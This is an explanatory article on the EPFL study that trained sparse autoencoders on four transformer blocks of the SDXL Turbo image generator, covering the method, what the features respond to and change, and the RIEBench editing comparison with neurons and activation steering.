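# Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo: the EPFL study of how an image generator works inside

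## The image generator, the sparse autoencoder and how the study combined them

SDXL Turbo is an open image generator that turns a written prompt into a picture in as little as one pass of its neural network. Internally, it works with long lists of numbers that have no obvious meaning to people. In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of four parts of the network. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features matched things a person can name, such as a tuxedo, the buttons on a suit or tiger stripes. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a feature while the picture was forming, the picture often changed as the feature's name would suggest. The four parts also seemed to have different roles. One mostly sets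 the composition, another adds local detail, a third handles colour and style, and the role of the fourth stayed unclear.

The first version appeared in October 2024. Its six authors, Viacheslav Surkov, Chris Wendler, Mikhail Terekhov, Justin Deschenaux, Robert West and Caglar Gulcehre, were all at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. In May 2025 they replaced it with a much longer text under a new title, *One-Step is Enough*, and Antonio Mari and David Bau joined as authors. This version appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) kept the four blocks and added RIEBench, a test that edits images by moving features from one generation into another. They also added evidence that the features keep working when the generator takes more steps, and in the original model from which SDXL Turbo descends.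 The new title refers to the finding that training on one-step generations was enough for this transfer. This version also includes an SAE for FLUX, an unrelated generator.

### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, its makers blend a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon,$$

where the share of noise grows with $t$, and the network learns to undo the blend. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of it at each denoising step until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL base) does this on a compressed version of the image, which a second network expands into pixels at the end, because denoising every pixel directly costs far more computation. Its training schedule has 1,000 noise levels, and in practice 20 to 50 steps give good images. SDXL Turbo is a distilled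 copy: its makers trained it to reach in one to four steps what takes the original dozens. That made it a convenient subject, since in one-step mode there is only a single pass to explain.

The denoising network is a U-net. A down-sampling path shrinks the image representation in three stages, a bottleneck processes the resulting small grid, and an up-sampling path enlarges it in three more stages. The prompt enters the network at 11 transformer blocks, each containing several layers with two kinds of attention. Self-attention lets every position in the grid use information from every other position, and cross-attention lets it use information from the prompt, which a text encoder has already turned into vectors.

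The four blocks in the study are named by their position in the network, counting from zero. Down.2.1 is the second transformer block of the third down-sampling stage, mid.0 is in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are the first two blocks of the first up-sampling stage. Data passes through them in that order. The researchers picked these four because they had the largest effect on the image out of the 11 blocks. All four work on a grid of 16 by 16 positions, so each position covers a 32-pixel-wide square of a 512 by 512 pixel image. Goodfire, an interpretability company that later trained its own SAE on down.2.1, likens these 256 patches to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model processes.

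### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so collecting the images that excite a single neuron often fails to explain what is happening inside the model.

A common explanation is superposition. At each grid position, a block of SDXL Turbo outputs a vector of 1,280 numbers. If the network has to represent more than 1,280 concepts, it cannot reserve one number for each, but it can give each concept a direction in the 1,280-dimensional space. At most 1,280 directions can be exactly perpendicular in that space, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular, and the small overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. If this explanation is right, the readable units are directions spread across many neurons, and a method that searches for sparse sums of directions might find them. Researchers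 had already used SAEs this way on language models, with enough success that the EPFL group adopted them.

### The autoencoder, step by step

A transformer block adds something to the data that passes through it and leaves the rest in place. The authors therefore trained on the addition alone. With $D^{in}_{ij}$ and $D^{out}_{ij}$ for the vectors that enter and leave the block at row $i$ and column $j$, the block update is

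$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{out}_{ij} - D^{in}_{ij}.$$

A feature learned from these differences describes what one block contributes, and leaves out whatever earlier blocks had already put there.

Call one such update $h$. The encoder assigns a coefficient to every feature in the dictionary:

$$s = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{act})\big).$$

Here $W^{enc}$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature, and $b_{pre}$ and $b_{act}$ are learned offsets. ReLU turns negative values into zero. TopK then keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets all others to zero, so $k$ fixes how many features the SAE may use at each position. The decoder rebuilds the vector from what is left:

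$$h' = W^{dec}s + b_{pre} = b_{pre} + \sum_{\rho} s_\rho f_\rho,$$

where $f_\rho$, a column of $W^{dec}$, is the direction of feature number $\rho$.

A toy case with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose vectors have three entries, the dictionary has five features, $k=2$ and the decoder's offset is zero. Let the update be $h = (2.2,\ 3.1,\ 3.9)$, and let the encoder produce the scores 2.0, 0.1, −0.4, 5.0 and 0.3. TopK keeps the first and the fourth. If $f_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $f_4 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, the decoder returns

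$$h' = 2.0\,f_1 + 5.0\,f_4 = (2,\ 3,\ 4).$$

The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.06$. With $k=1$, only the fourth feature would be kept, the reconstruction would be $(0, 3, 4)$, and the error would rise to 4.86.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this squared error small across all examples. Nobody supplies labels, so whatever meaning the features have emerges from the data. One practical trouble is that some features may never make it into the top $k$. They then receive no training signal and stay useless, or "dead". Surkov and colleagues followed a recipe that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for language models, which adds a second term to the loss:

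$$L = \lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad e = h - h'.$$

The vector $e$ is the part that the main reconstruction missed, $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of $e$ from dead features only, and $\alpha$ is a weight. This gives dead features a training signal. The researchers observed no dead features in any of their finished SAEs.

To collect data, the researchers ran SDXL Turbo in one-step mode on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a public collection of machine-written image captions. Each run produces 256 update vectors per block, which gives 384 million vectors for each SAE. Most of the work uses dictionaries of 5,120 features, four times the number of entries in each vector.

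Each block has its own SAE, which treats all 256 positions alike. SDXL Turbo attaches no explicit position signal to the grid, but the blocks' inputs still contain information about position. Simple linear classifiers trained to recover row and column from a block's input reached 95.6% to 99.4% accuracy, depending on the block. This makes it plausible that the SAEs can learn features tied to a place in the picture, such as "left edge of the main object". It isn't proof, because the SAEs work on the blocks' updates and the classifiers were tested on the inputs.

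Most of the published pictures of individual features come from the study's first working SAEs, which use $k=10$, but the RIEBench results for SDXL Turbo come from later SAEs with $k=160$, which the authors call their best. At $k=10$, the SAE describes a block's whole update with at most 2,560 nonzero coefficients, compared with 327,680 numbers in the raw update. At $k=160$, it can use sixteen times as many coefficients. Each SAE also starts from random weights and learns its own dictionary, so feature 4977 in one has no particular relation to feature 4977 in another. Evidence that the $k=10$ features are readable therefore does not automatically apply to the $k=160$ features used for editing.

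### What the reconstruction loses

The study repeatedly uses two scores, CLIP similarity and LPIPS. CLIP is a separate model, trained on images and their captions, that maps both pictures and text to vectors in one shared space. CLIP similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, which indicates how similar two images, or an image and a text, are in content. Its useful range is narrow. In the study's measurements, random pairs of generated images average 0.57 and images from the same prompt average 0.89. LPIPS measures how different two images look, with a score of zero for identical images. It passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses, which matches human judgement better than comparing the images pixel by pixel.

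To see how much the SAEs miss, the authors took 100 random LAION-COCO prompts, replaced one block's update with its reconstruction, and compared the resulting images with the untouched ones. These are the results for dictionaries of 5,120 features:

| Block | Explained variance, k=10 | LPIPS, k=10 | Explained variance, k=20 | LPIPS, k=20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 0.258 | 78.8% | 0.219 |
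| mid.0 | 58.8% | 0.163 | 66.5% | 0.133 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 0.162 | 70.6% | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 0.145 | 74.2% | 0.110 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the updates that the reconstruction reproduces. At $k=10$, the reconstruction leaves out between a quarter and two fifths of that variation. Explained variance also depends on dictionary size. For down.2.1, it falls from 73.7% with 5,120 features to 62.8% with 640.

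The reconstruction of down.2.1 has the best explained variance but damages the image most, probably because the image depends so heavily on this block that even a small error in its update shows. In a separate run on 20 prompts, Surkov and colleagues deleted blocks outright, and deleting down.2.1 gave an LPIPS of 0.512. By this rough comparison, using the $k=10$ reconstruction does half as much damage as removing the block's update entirely. Deleting up.0.1 gave 0.521, and its reconstruction does a little over a quarter as much damage. They call the deviations minor, which seems fair for up.0.1 but seems to understate the damage for down.2.1.

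They did act on the problem. If an experimenter encodes an update, changes one coefficient and decodes the result, the image changes for two reasons at once: the edit, and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. So the authors leave the original update in place and add the feature's direction to it,

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, s_{\rho,ij}\, f_\rho,$$

where $s_{\rho,ij}$ is the feature's coefficient at that position and $\beta$ sets the strength and sign of the intervention. In the toy case, $\beta = -1$ for the fourth feature turns $(2.2,\ 3.1,\ 3.9)$ into $(2.2,\ 0.1,\ -0.1)$. Editing the reconstruction would have given $(2, 0, 0)$, with the small remainders wiped out.

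The part of the block's update that the dictionary doesn't explain still affects every edited image. This keeps the comparison clean, but it limits what a successful edit can prove. If adding a direction puts stripes on a cat, that direction has a causal effect on stripes, but the result doesn't establish that the dictionary as a whole accounts for what the block does.

### Was the study the first of its kind?

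The authors describe their work in the 2025 abstract as the first investigation of SAEs for interpretability in text-to-image diffusion models. They make the same claim about the October 2024 version on their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*. Two other projects are close enough to the study that the claim should be checked against them.

The earlier one is a LessWrong post of 20 June 2024, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, by Gytis Daujotas. He trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. He then changed features in an embedding and passed the result to Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that generates pictures from such embeddings. The edits worked well, and users could change the time of day in a photo or move its subject into another photo. Daujotas met the same reconstruction problem as the EPFL group and solved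 it in an equivalent way. He added the lost remainder back after decoding, which has the same effect as adding a direction to the original vector because the decoder is linear. His dictionary was much larger, with 163,840 features, but about 105,000 of them were dead. Daujotas used SAE features to steer a diffusion model's pictures four months before the EPFL study, but he decomposed the model's input, a single vector for the whole image. The EPFL group decomposed vectors from within the denoising network, block by block and position by position. They cite his post and draw this distinction themselves.

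The second project did look inside a diffusion model. In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find interpretable directions in the model's latent space. "H-space" usually means the activations at the U-net's bottleneck, roughly where mid.0 sits. They report that changing a single SAE neuron at a single denoising step altered the output in meaningful ways. Their paper was part of SafeGenAi, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop held that December, some weeks after the first EPFL version went online. Workshop papers exist well before the meeting, so we can't tell from these dates who had results first. Surkov and colleagues do not cite the paper.

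*Revelio*, which applies the same kind of top-$k$ autoencoder to several diffusion models, followed soon after, in November 2024. An undated blog post, *Gazing in the Latent Space with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a project that applied SAEs to FLUX. The project began in "early October", presumably also of 2024, and steering produced only weak results.

The EPFL group's claim to be first holds as worded, largely because it is limited to text-to-image models. A claim to the first SAE inside any diffusion model would be hard to defend, because Ijishakin and colleagues present their method as one for diffusion models in general. The conclusion of the 2025 version goes further and claims that no earlier academic work had "mechanistically" interpreted the activations inside a modern text-to-image generator. Whether that is true depends on how strictly one takes "mechanistically", since the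 same paper cites several earlier studies that used other methods to find meaningful directions in the latent space of diffusion models.

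## What the features respond to and what they change

An SAE can only find what its block adds to the image, so the choice of blocks limited what the study could discover. To choose them, Surkov and colleagues disabled each of the 11 transformer blocks in turn by leaving out its update. They generated pictures for five prompts and compared them by eye with pictures from the unmodified model. Without down.2.1, the whole composition changed, including the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Without up.0.1, most of the colour and texture disappeared. Disabling up.0.0 removed local details but left the composition mostly intact. Disabling mid.0 also changed the picture, but the researchers found the change hard to describe.

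LPIPS measurements on 20 prompts support the choice of blocks, which would otherwise rest on weak evidence from five prompts judged by eye. Down.2.1 and up.0.1 scored about 0.5, up.0.0 scored 0.395, and mid.0 scored 0.345. The next block, up.0.2, scored 0.281, and the remaining six scored between 0.16 and 0.25.

The same measurement also exposed a gap in the study, which explains only the parts of the network that take the prompt as input. The U-net also contains ResNet blocks, convolutional layers that don't take the prompt as input, and disabling the last of these gave an LPIPS of 0.851. Three other ResNet blocks also scored higher than any transformer block. Some of them are close to the network's input or output, where any damage would probably garble the picture regardless of its content, but one is in the same down-sampling stage as down.2.1. The authors added these numbers while answering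 the NeurIPS reviewers and suggest studying the ResNet blocks in future work.

SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) had reached the same division with IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets SDXL take a reference picture alongside the text. They examined how the reference picture acted through each attention block and, judging by eye, found that up.0.1 carried colour, material and atmosphere, while down.2.1 carried structure and composition. The EPFL group acknowledges the nicknames and claims only to have made the first thorough and fine-grained study of these blocks.

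### Three ways to look at a feature

The simplest way is to see where a feature is active. Its coefficients form a 16 by 16 grid, which the researchers enlarge and lay over the picture as a heatmap. They also rank generated images by the feature's average coefficient,

$$a_\rho(x) = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i,j} s_{\rho,ij}(x),$$

where $x$ stands for one generation, and look at the images that come out on top. Slides by Surkov and colleagues label a few features on this basis. Two in down.2.1 respond to folders and kitchen tables, two in up.0.0 respond to the stems of glasses and the edges of roofs, and one from the middle of the network responds to whatever is highest in a group. Because the ranking uses an average over the whole grid, it favours images in which the feature covers a large area. A strong response to a single shirt button can rank below a weak response spread across the picture.

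Heatmaps and top images show what a feature correlates with, but not whether the generator uses it. To test that, the researchers strengthen or weaken the feature wherever it is already active, using the intervention from the previous section with strength $\beta$. A value of −1 cancels the feature's contribution. The published tests go to −5 and −10, which reverses the contribution and makes it several times as large. The SAE never produces a negative coefficient, so a picture made at −10 shows more than the effect of removing the feature.

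A third method removes the context. The researchers give the generator an empty prompt, discard the chosen block's update altogether and put a single feature in its place at every position:

$$D^{out}_{ij} = D^{in}_{ij} + \gamma\, k\, \mu_\rho\, f_\rho.$$

Here $\mu_\rho$ is the feature's average coefficient where it is active, $k$ compensates for the missing features, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The resulting picture works as a preview of the feature, and according to *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, Goodfire adopted such previews for its own feature map. The preview also reflects updates from all the other blocks, which still run.

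The group also built SAEPaint, a public demo that lets users paint a feature onto part of an image. The painted area becomes a mask $M$ with ones inside and zeros outside. The user chooses a strength $\alpha$, and the demo adds $\alpha M_{ij} f_\rho$ to the block's update. Unlike the modulation with $\beta$, this can put a feature where it was not active before, such as a tiger's coat on a pirate's face. The demo offers all four dictionaries, with more than 20,000 features in total.

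### A professor sloth at a barbecue

The authors combined these views in a case study of one prompt, which asks for a cinematic shot of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In each block, they examined the features with the highest average coefficients.

In down.2.1, several of these features corresponded to phrases in the prompt, one each for the sloth, the tuxedo and the party. Another was active on the strings of lights in the background, and weakening it removed the lights. But weakening the tuxedo feature only changed the kind of suit the sloth wore, so the clothing must also depend on something else, perhaps other features or the part of the update that the SAE doesn't capture. With an empty prompt, features from this block often produced things related to their top images.

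The features of up.0.0 responded to smaller things, such as the buttons on the suit, the collar and the animal's lower jaw. Changing these features mostly affected those places. With an empty prompt, the authors saw no connection between the previews and the images that activated the features most. Their explanation is that up.0.0 can edit a detail only when the surrounding picture gives it a suitable context, such as a neck for a collar.

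The active features in up.0.1 matched the prompt less directly and concerned light, shadow, colour and animal fur. Strengthening some of them darkened an area, while weakening them lit it up. This fits the effect of a large negative $\beta$, which removes a feature and also pushes towards its reverse. With an empty prompt, the same features produced texture-like pictures with no recognisable subject.

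The heatmaps for mid.0 features were often easy to describe. One feature traced the left edge of the main object, and another picked out the people in the background. But strengthening or weakening these features barely changed the image, so knowing what a mid.0 feature responds to doesn't tell us what the generator uses it for.

The heatmaps from one prompt are useful for forming hypotheses about the blocks, but people who know the prompt will easily find its phrases in them. The measurements across many features test those hypotheses better.

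### Do a feature's top images have anything in common?

To measure how specific a feature is, the authors drew ten images at random from the top 5% for that feature and averaged the CLIP similarity of every pair. If the feature stands for one thing, its images should resemble each other. The table gives this score averaged over the features of each block, along with two other scores described below.

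| Block | Specificity, SAE features | Specificity, neurons | Texture score | Colour distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 90.7 |

Images from the same prompt score 0.89, a practical ceiling. The features of down.2.1 cover about 60% of the distance from the random-image score to that ceiling, those of mid.0 about 40%, and neurons 25% to 30%. For down.2.1, the authors also tried principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. The first 50 directions scored 0.66, about the same as neurons, and the average over all directions was 0.58.

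SAE features score higher on average than neurons in every block. In mid.0 the difference is only 0.03. The samples are large enough that this is unlikely to be due to chance, but individual features there have a standard deviation of 0.10, so many of them must score no better than a typical neuron.

CLIP compares whole images, which limits what specificity can measure. A feature that responds consistently to the left edge of the main object could still score low, because its top images may show a vase, a dog and a car. Ten wedding photos, on the other hand, will score high even if the feature responds only to white cloth. As Wang and colleagues point out, CLIP's image embedding mixes content with style, so a high score can reflect shared content or shared style. The test also leaves out activations below the top 5%, where a feature might respond to quite different things.

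### Captions for one block

To find out what the features of down.2.1 mean, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, write a caption of at most 15 words for each one. For each feature, GPT-4o received five unrelated images, then a series in which the feature grew stronger, and finally the five images that activated it most strongly. It also received copies with the inactive regions faded out, which showed where the feature was active. Many captions name ordinary things, such as sneakers, indoor plants, or glasses and sunglasses. Others are vague, such as "Handling or manipulating various objects". The researchers found the captions for the other three blocks unsatisfactory, so the following scores cover only down.2.1.

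The captions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.21 to their features' top images, compared with 0.12 for random images. To estimate an upper bound, the authors generated a picture from each caption and compared it with the caption, which gave 0.25. The captions' score was roughly 70% of the way from the random score to the upper bound.

To test causality, the researchers compared each caption with the picture that its feature produced under an empty prompt, and the average score was 0.19. This is the more telling result because GPT-4o wasn't given the empty-prompt pictures. It described images in which a feature was active, and its descriptions fitted the pictures produced by switching on the feature alone nearly as well. If the features merely accompanied objects that some other mechanism produced, there would be no reason for this agreement. The average doesn't show how many of the features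 work. The researchers give no corresponding figure for neurons, so we can't tell how much of the causal effect depends on having an SAE.

Conversely, sensitivity measures whether a feature becomes active when it should. For each caption, the researchers picked the 100 most similar prompts out of 1.5 million and generated images from them. They counted how often the feature was active on more than a given share of the image area.

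| Active area | Matching prompts | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| more than 0% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| more than 10% | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| more than 30% | 0.27 | 0.001 |

The contrast with the baseline is large, yet in 40% of the cases the feature was not active anywhere in the picture. The authors suggest that some captions are imprecise and that SDXL Turbo sometimes fails to follow the prompt. The SAE's limit on active features may also contribute. If only ten can be active at a position, a feature for running shoes may be active instead of the "sneakers" feature. The average of 0.60 has a standard deviation of 0.32, so results differ greatly between features. An inactive down.2.1 feature doesn't necessarily mean that its subject is missing from the picture.

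### Texture, colour and reach

The texture score is the CLIP similarity between a preview and the word "texture", used to test the impression that up.0.1's previews look like textures. Up.0.1 has the highest average, 0.20, and mid.0 has the lowest, 0.14, hardly above random images. Photographs of real textures scored 0.18, lower than up.0.1's previews, which suggests treating the score as a rough ranking. Up.0.0, the supposed detail block, also reaches 0.18. The method may favour textures, since it adds the same direction at all 256 positions, although the authors note that up.0.1 usually acts locally. A late block also has little network left after it to turn a uniform input into a scene.

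To test whether features respond to particular colours, the researchers computed the average colour of the regions where a feature is active, weighted by the feature's strength, and then measured how far the pixels there lie from that average. The distance is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, with a maximum of 765. A low number means that the feature is active in regions of similar colour. The distance is 73.8 for up.0.1 and about 85 for the other three blocks, compared with 90.7 for random images. The features in up.0.1 are thus moderately colour-specific, as one would expect if many of them respond to patterns or materials that come in several colours.

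Another test asks how far an edit spreads. The authors strengthened or weakened a feature in its top images and measured the change in pixel colours separately in two regions. The inside region consists of places where the feature is more active than in half of the image's patches, and the outside region of places where it isn't active at all. The published table has a problem here. Its caption gives the order of each pair of numbers as "outside/inside", and the first number is always the larger. Read that way, every block would change the picture more where the feature is inactive, yet the text concludes that edits in up.0.0 and up.0.1 act more strongly inside. The text must be right and the caption reversed. The intervention multiplies the feature's direction by its coefficient, so it adds exactly nothing where the coefficient is zero, and any change there must have spread from elsewhere.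 With the labels corrected, the results at the two largest strengths are as follows:

| Block | Inside / outside at +10 | Ratio | Inside / outside at −10 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 128.9 / 105.6 | 1.2 | 148.2 / 116.0 | 1.3 |
| mid.0 | 59.9 / 29.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 | 2.1 |
| up.0.0 | 88.6 / 37.1 | 2.4 | 105.3 / 38.4 | 2.7 |
| up.0.1 | 98.9 / 34.7 | 2.8 | 125.0 / 26.8 | 4.7 |

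An edit in down.2.1 changes the rest of the picture almost as much as the edited area, while the effect of an edit in up.0.1 stays mostly within that area. This fits the idea of a composition block and a style block, but the order of the blocks could also explain at least part of the difference. The ratio of change inside the edited area to change outside it rises in exactly the order in which data passes through the four blocks, and it does so at ±5 as well. Each later attention layer can spread a change further across the grid, and an edit in down.2.1 has the most layers still to pass through. The table can't separate the effect of a block's special role from the effect of its position.

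### How well the roles hold up

Surkov and colleagues propose, as a preliminary hypothesis, that down.2.1 sets the overall composition, mid.0 encodes low-level semantics, up.0.0 adds details based on both, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. They compare this to earlier work on diffusion models with many steps, where layout forms in the early steps, then content, and finally material and style. SDXL Turbo seems to follow a similar order from layer to layer within one pass.

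The evidence is strongest for up.0.1's role in colour and texture. Disabling the block removes both, its features have the highest texture score and the most uniform colours, and Wang and colleagues found the same role with a method that doesn't use SAEs. The other evidence is sufficient even if one discounts the texture and locality scores for the reasons above.

Down.2.1 clearly matters a great deal, but "composition" describes its role only loosely. In the disabling experiment, the word refers to size, orientation and framing. According to the project page, the block defines what the picture will show, while the conference slides summarise its role as "Change style / add object". Two of the researchers' favourite features from this block make a picture look evil or turn it into a cartoon, which most people would call style. The captions mostly name objects and settings. The feature evidence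 therefore supports the view that down.2.1 helps decide what kind of picture appears, but provides less information about where things go in it. In a later editing test, the selection method seldom picked features from down.2.1, which surprised the researchers.

"Details" fairly describes up.0.0's features in the sloth picture, though details and style overlap. *One-Shot Learning for Pose-Guided Person Image Synthesis in the Wild* (2024) repeated the search for style blocks while building a tool for changing people's poses, and found that up.0.0 also contributes to style. SDXL's blocks do seem to specialise somewhat. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) fed a different prompt to one block at a time and found one block that changed the subject while the background stayed the same, and another that did the reverse. But a block that matters most for one attribute may still affect several others.

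The hypothesis has little support for mid.0. The block has the lowest specificity of the four, its edits change the fewest pixels, and its previews hardly differ from random images on the texture score. The label "low-level semantics" places the block in the sequence but doesn't predict what an edit there would do. The authors acknowledge that its role is "less defined" and suspect that it encodes something more abstract. They may be right, since disabling the whole block noticeably alters the picture. Its contribution may lie in combinations of features, which tests of one feature at a time would miss.

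## An editing test against neurons and activation steering

Most of the tests so far changed one feature at a time. RIEBench, the editing test by Surkov and colleagues, moves many features at once, chosen by a formula. It also compares the SAEs with two simpler methods, which make the same edits with individual neurons or raw activations. If a simpler method edited pictures just as well, the ability of SAE features to change a picture would be weak evidence that the dictionary is useful.

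### From a bunny to a pig

In one example, SDXL Turbo generates pictures from the prompts "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes", starting from the same random noise. The bunny generation is called the target, because features will go into it, and the pig generation is called the source. Since the noise and nearly all the words are the same, most of the difference between the two sets of activations should come from the animal.

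Next, the researchers give the words "bunny" and "pig" to grounded SAM2, a tool that outlines whatever object a short text names. This produces a mask for each picture, $M^{tgt}$ and $M^{src}$. For every feature, they average the coefficient over the mask,

$$\bar{s}^{\,src}_\rho = \frac{1}{|M^{src}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M^{src}} s^{src}_{\rho,ij},$$

and do the same for the target. They then rank the features by

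$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{\bar{s}^{\,src}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}\bar{s}^{\,src}_{\rho'}} - \frac{\bar{s}^{\,tgt}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}\bar{s}^{\,tgt}_{\rho'}}.$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all the SAE activity inside the mask, so $\gamma_\rho$ is high for features with a larger share in the pig than in the bunny.

To illustrate the ranking with invented numbers, suppose the features of one block add up to 20 units of activity in the pig's mask (the source) and 25 in the bunny's (the target). A snout feature with 6 units in the source and 1 in the target scores $6/20 - 1/25 = 0.30 - 0.04 = 0.26$ and ranks near the top. A feature for big eyes, with 4 units in the source and 5 in the target, scores $0.20 - 0.20 = 0$, even though it is active in both pictures. A feature for long ears, with none in the source and 10 units in the target, scores −0.40 and ranks at the bottom.

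The researchers put the scores from all four blocks into one list. They then run the generator again with the bunny prompt, adding the features from the top of the list and subtracting those from the bottom. Where an edit adds and subtracts at the same positions, the new block update is

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\Big(\sum_{\rho\in \text{top}} \bar{s}^{\,src}_\rho f_\rho - \sum_{\rho\in \text{bottom}} \bar{s}^{\,tgt}_\rho f_\rho\Big),$$

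where $\beta$ is the strength of the edit. The prompt still asks for a bunny, so anything pig-like in the result comes from the intervention. Every position in a mask receives the same addition, which means that the edit carries no information about where on the pig the snout was.

The researchers choose masks differently when adding or deleting objects. To put flowers in a woman's hair, they use the flowers' outline from the source picture for both generations, because the target picture has no flowers to outline. To delete an object, they use its outline from the target picture for both.

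### 296 pairs of prompts

The prompts come from PIEBench, an existing benchmark for editing images by changing a prompt. The study used nine of its ten categories of edits, leaving out "random". For the first 50 examples in each category, the researchers wrote the instructions for grounded SAM2 by hand, generated both pictures from a fixed random seed, and inspected them. They kept a pair only if the pictures showed everything relevant to the edit and the masks covered exactly that.

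| Edit | Pairs kept | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change object | 36 | A bunny becomes a pig |
| Add object | 27 | A woman gets flowers in her hair |
| Delete object | 43 | A lion at a table loses its laptop |
| Change content | 21 | A calm woman laughs |
| Change pose | 20 | A dog lying down jumps up |
| Change colour | 30 | A black raven turns white |
| Change material | 26 | A young man becomes a robot |
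| Change background | 46 | A walk in the woods moves to a city |
| Change style | 47 | A photograph of a clown becomes pixel art |

This filtering makes sense for comparing methods. If SDXL Turbo fails to draw the pig, no method can take pig features from that generation, and if the mask covers the wrong area, every method works from the wrong part of the image. The researchers inspected the unedited pictures, so the filtering could not directly favour any method.

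However, the filter makes the task easier than ordinary editing. The results hold for cases where SDXL Turbo already follows both versions of the prompt well and a segmentation tool can outline the change cleanly. Edits with arbitrary prompts are likely to fail more often. The pose and content categories are also smaller, with only 20 and 21 pairs, so small differences between methods there are less reliable than differences in style or background.

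### Neurons and steering as rivals

The main comparison uses the SAEs with $k=160$. The neurons come from the MLP layers, which are fully connected layers that sit beside the attention layers in each transformer block. A block has ten MLP layers with 5,120 neurons each, for a total of 51,200 neurons per block and 204,800 in all. The researchers rank neurons much as they rank features, but they rescale the activations to make different layers comparable, and they use the absolute value of the difference because a neuron's activation can be negative.

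The comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage. The SAE was trained on a block's whole update, which includes the attention layers' contribution, and the neurons in the MLP layers don't represent that contribution directly. Any advantage the SAE shows over neurons therefore reflects both the choice of directions and where in the network the edit happens.

Activation steering needs no dictionary or training. It subtracts the average block update inside the bunny's mask from the average inside the pig's mask, then adds the difference to the new generation. The experimenter can change the strength of this edit but can't choose which parts of the difference to add.

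The demo on *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, which uses the earlier SAEs with $k=10$, lets visitors transfer 1 to 64 features in an edit. Its slider for neurons runs from 1,000 to 64,000, which is nearly a third of the neurons in the four blocks. These ranges suggest that a typical neuron contributes far less to an edit than a typical feature, although the demo doesn't measure this.

### More change in the right direction

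RIEBench scores each edited picture by its LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture and its CLIP similarity to the edit prompt, which asks for a pig. Neither score is enough alone, because an untouched picture has a perfect LPIPS score and a completely new picture of a pig could have a high CLIP similarity without preserving anything of the original.

The researchers vary the number of features and the strength of the edit, and plot CLIP similarity against LPIPS. A good method raises CLIP similarity without raising LPIPS much. The pictures should also become gradually more pig-like as the edit gets stronger.

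SAE features did better than both neurons and steering in eight of the nine categories, all except deleting objects. For a given LPIPS, they produced pictures that fitted the edit prompt better. Still, neurons also covered a good range of both scores, and the study describes the simple steering method as "highly effective".

They also observe that SAE edits at strength 1 approach the steering result as the number of transferred features grows. This follows from the arithmetic. Write $\bar{h}$ for the average update inside a mask and $\bar{e}$ for the average part of it that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If an edit moves every feature, the decoder's offsets cancel and the total addition is

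$$\sum_\rho \big(\bar{s}^{\,src}_\rho - \bar{s}^{\,tgt}_\rho\big) f_\rho = \big(\bar{h}^{src} - \bar{h}^{tgt}\big) - \big(\bar{e}^{\,src} - \bar{e}^{\,tgt}\big).$$

The first bracket on the right is exactly what steering adds. The second is the part of the difference that the dictionary misses.

An SAE edit that transfers every feature is therefore an imperfect copy of steering, so the advantage of SAE edits must come from transferring only some features. Steering transfers every difference between the two masked areas, including accidental differences in lighting or texture that have nothing to do with pigs. An SAE edit can transfer only the largest differences and leave the rest of the bunny picture alone, which gives finer control more than a stronger effect.

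Part of the SAE's lead over steering may come from having more settings to try. One published series of edited pictures shows transfers of 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 features, each at strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. That gives the SAE fifteen settings to steering's three, and so more chances to reach a good compromise between the two scores. The extra settings can't explain everything, because neurons also allow a choice of both number and strength and still did worse. A comparison with principal components would help, because they would also let an experimenter transfer only part of the difference, and computing them is much simpler than training an SAE.

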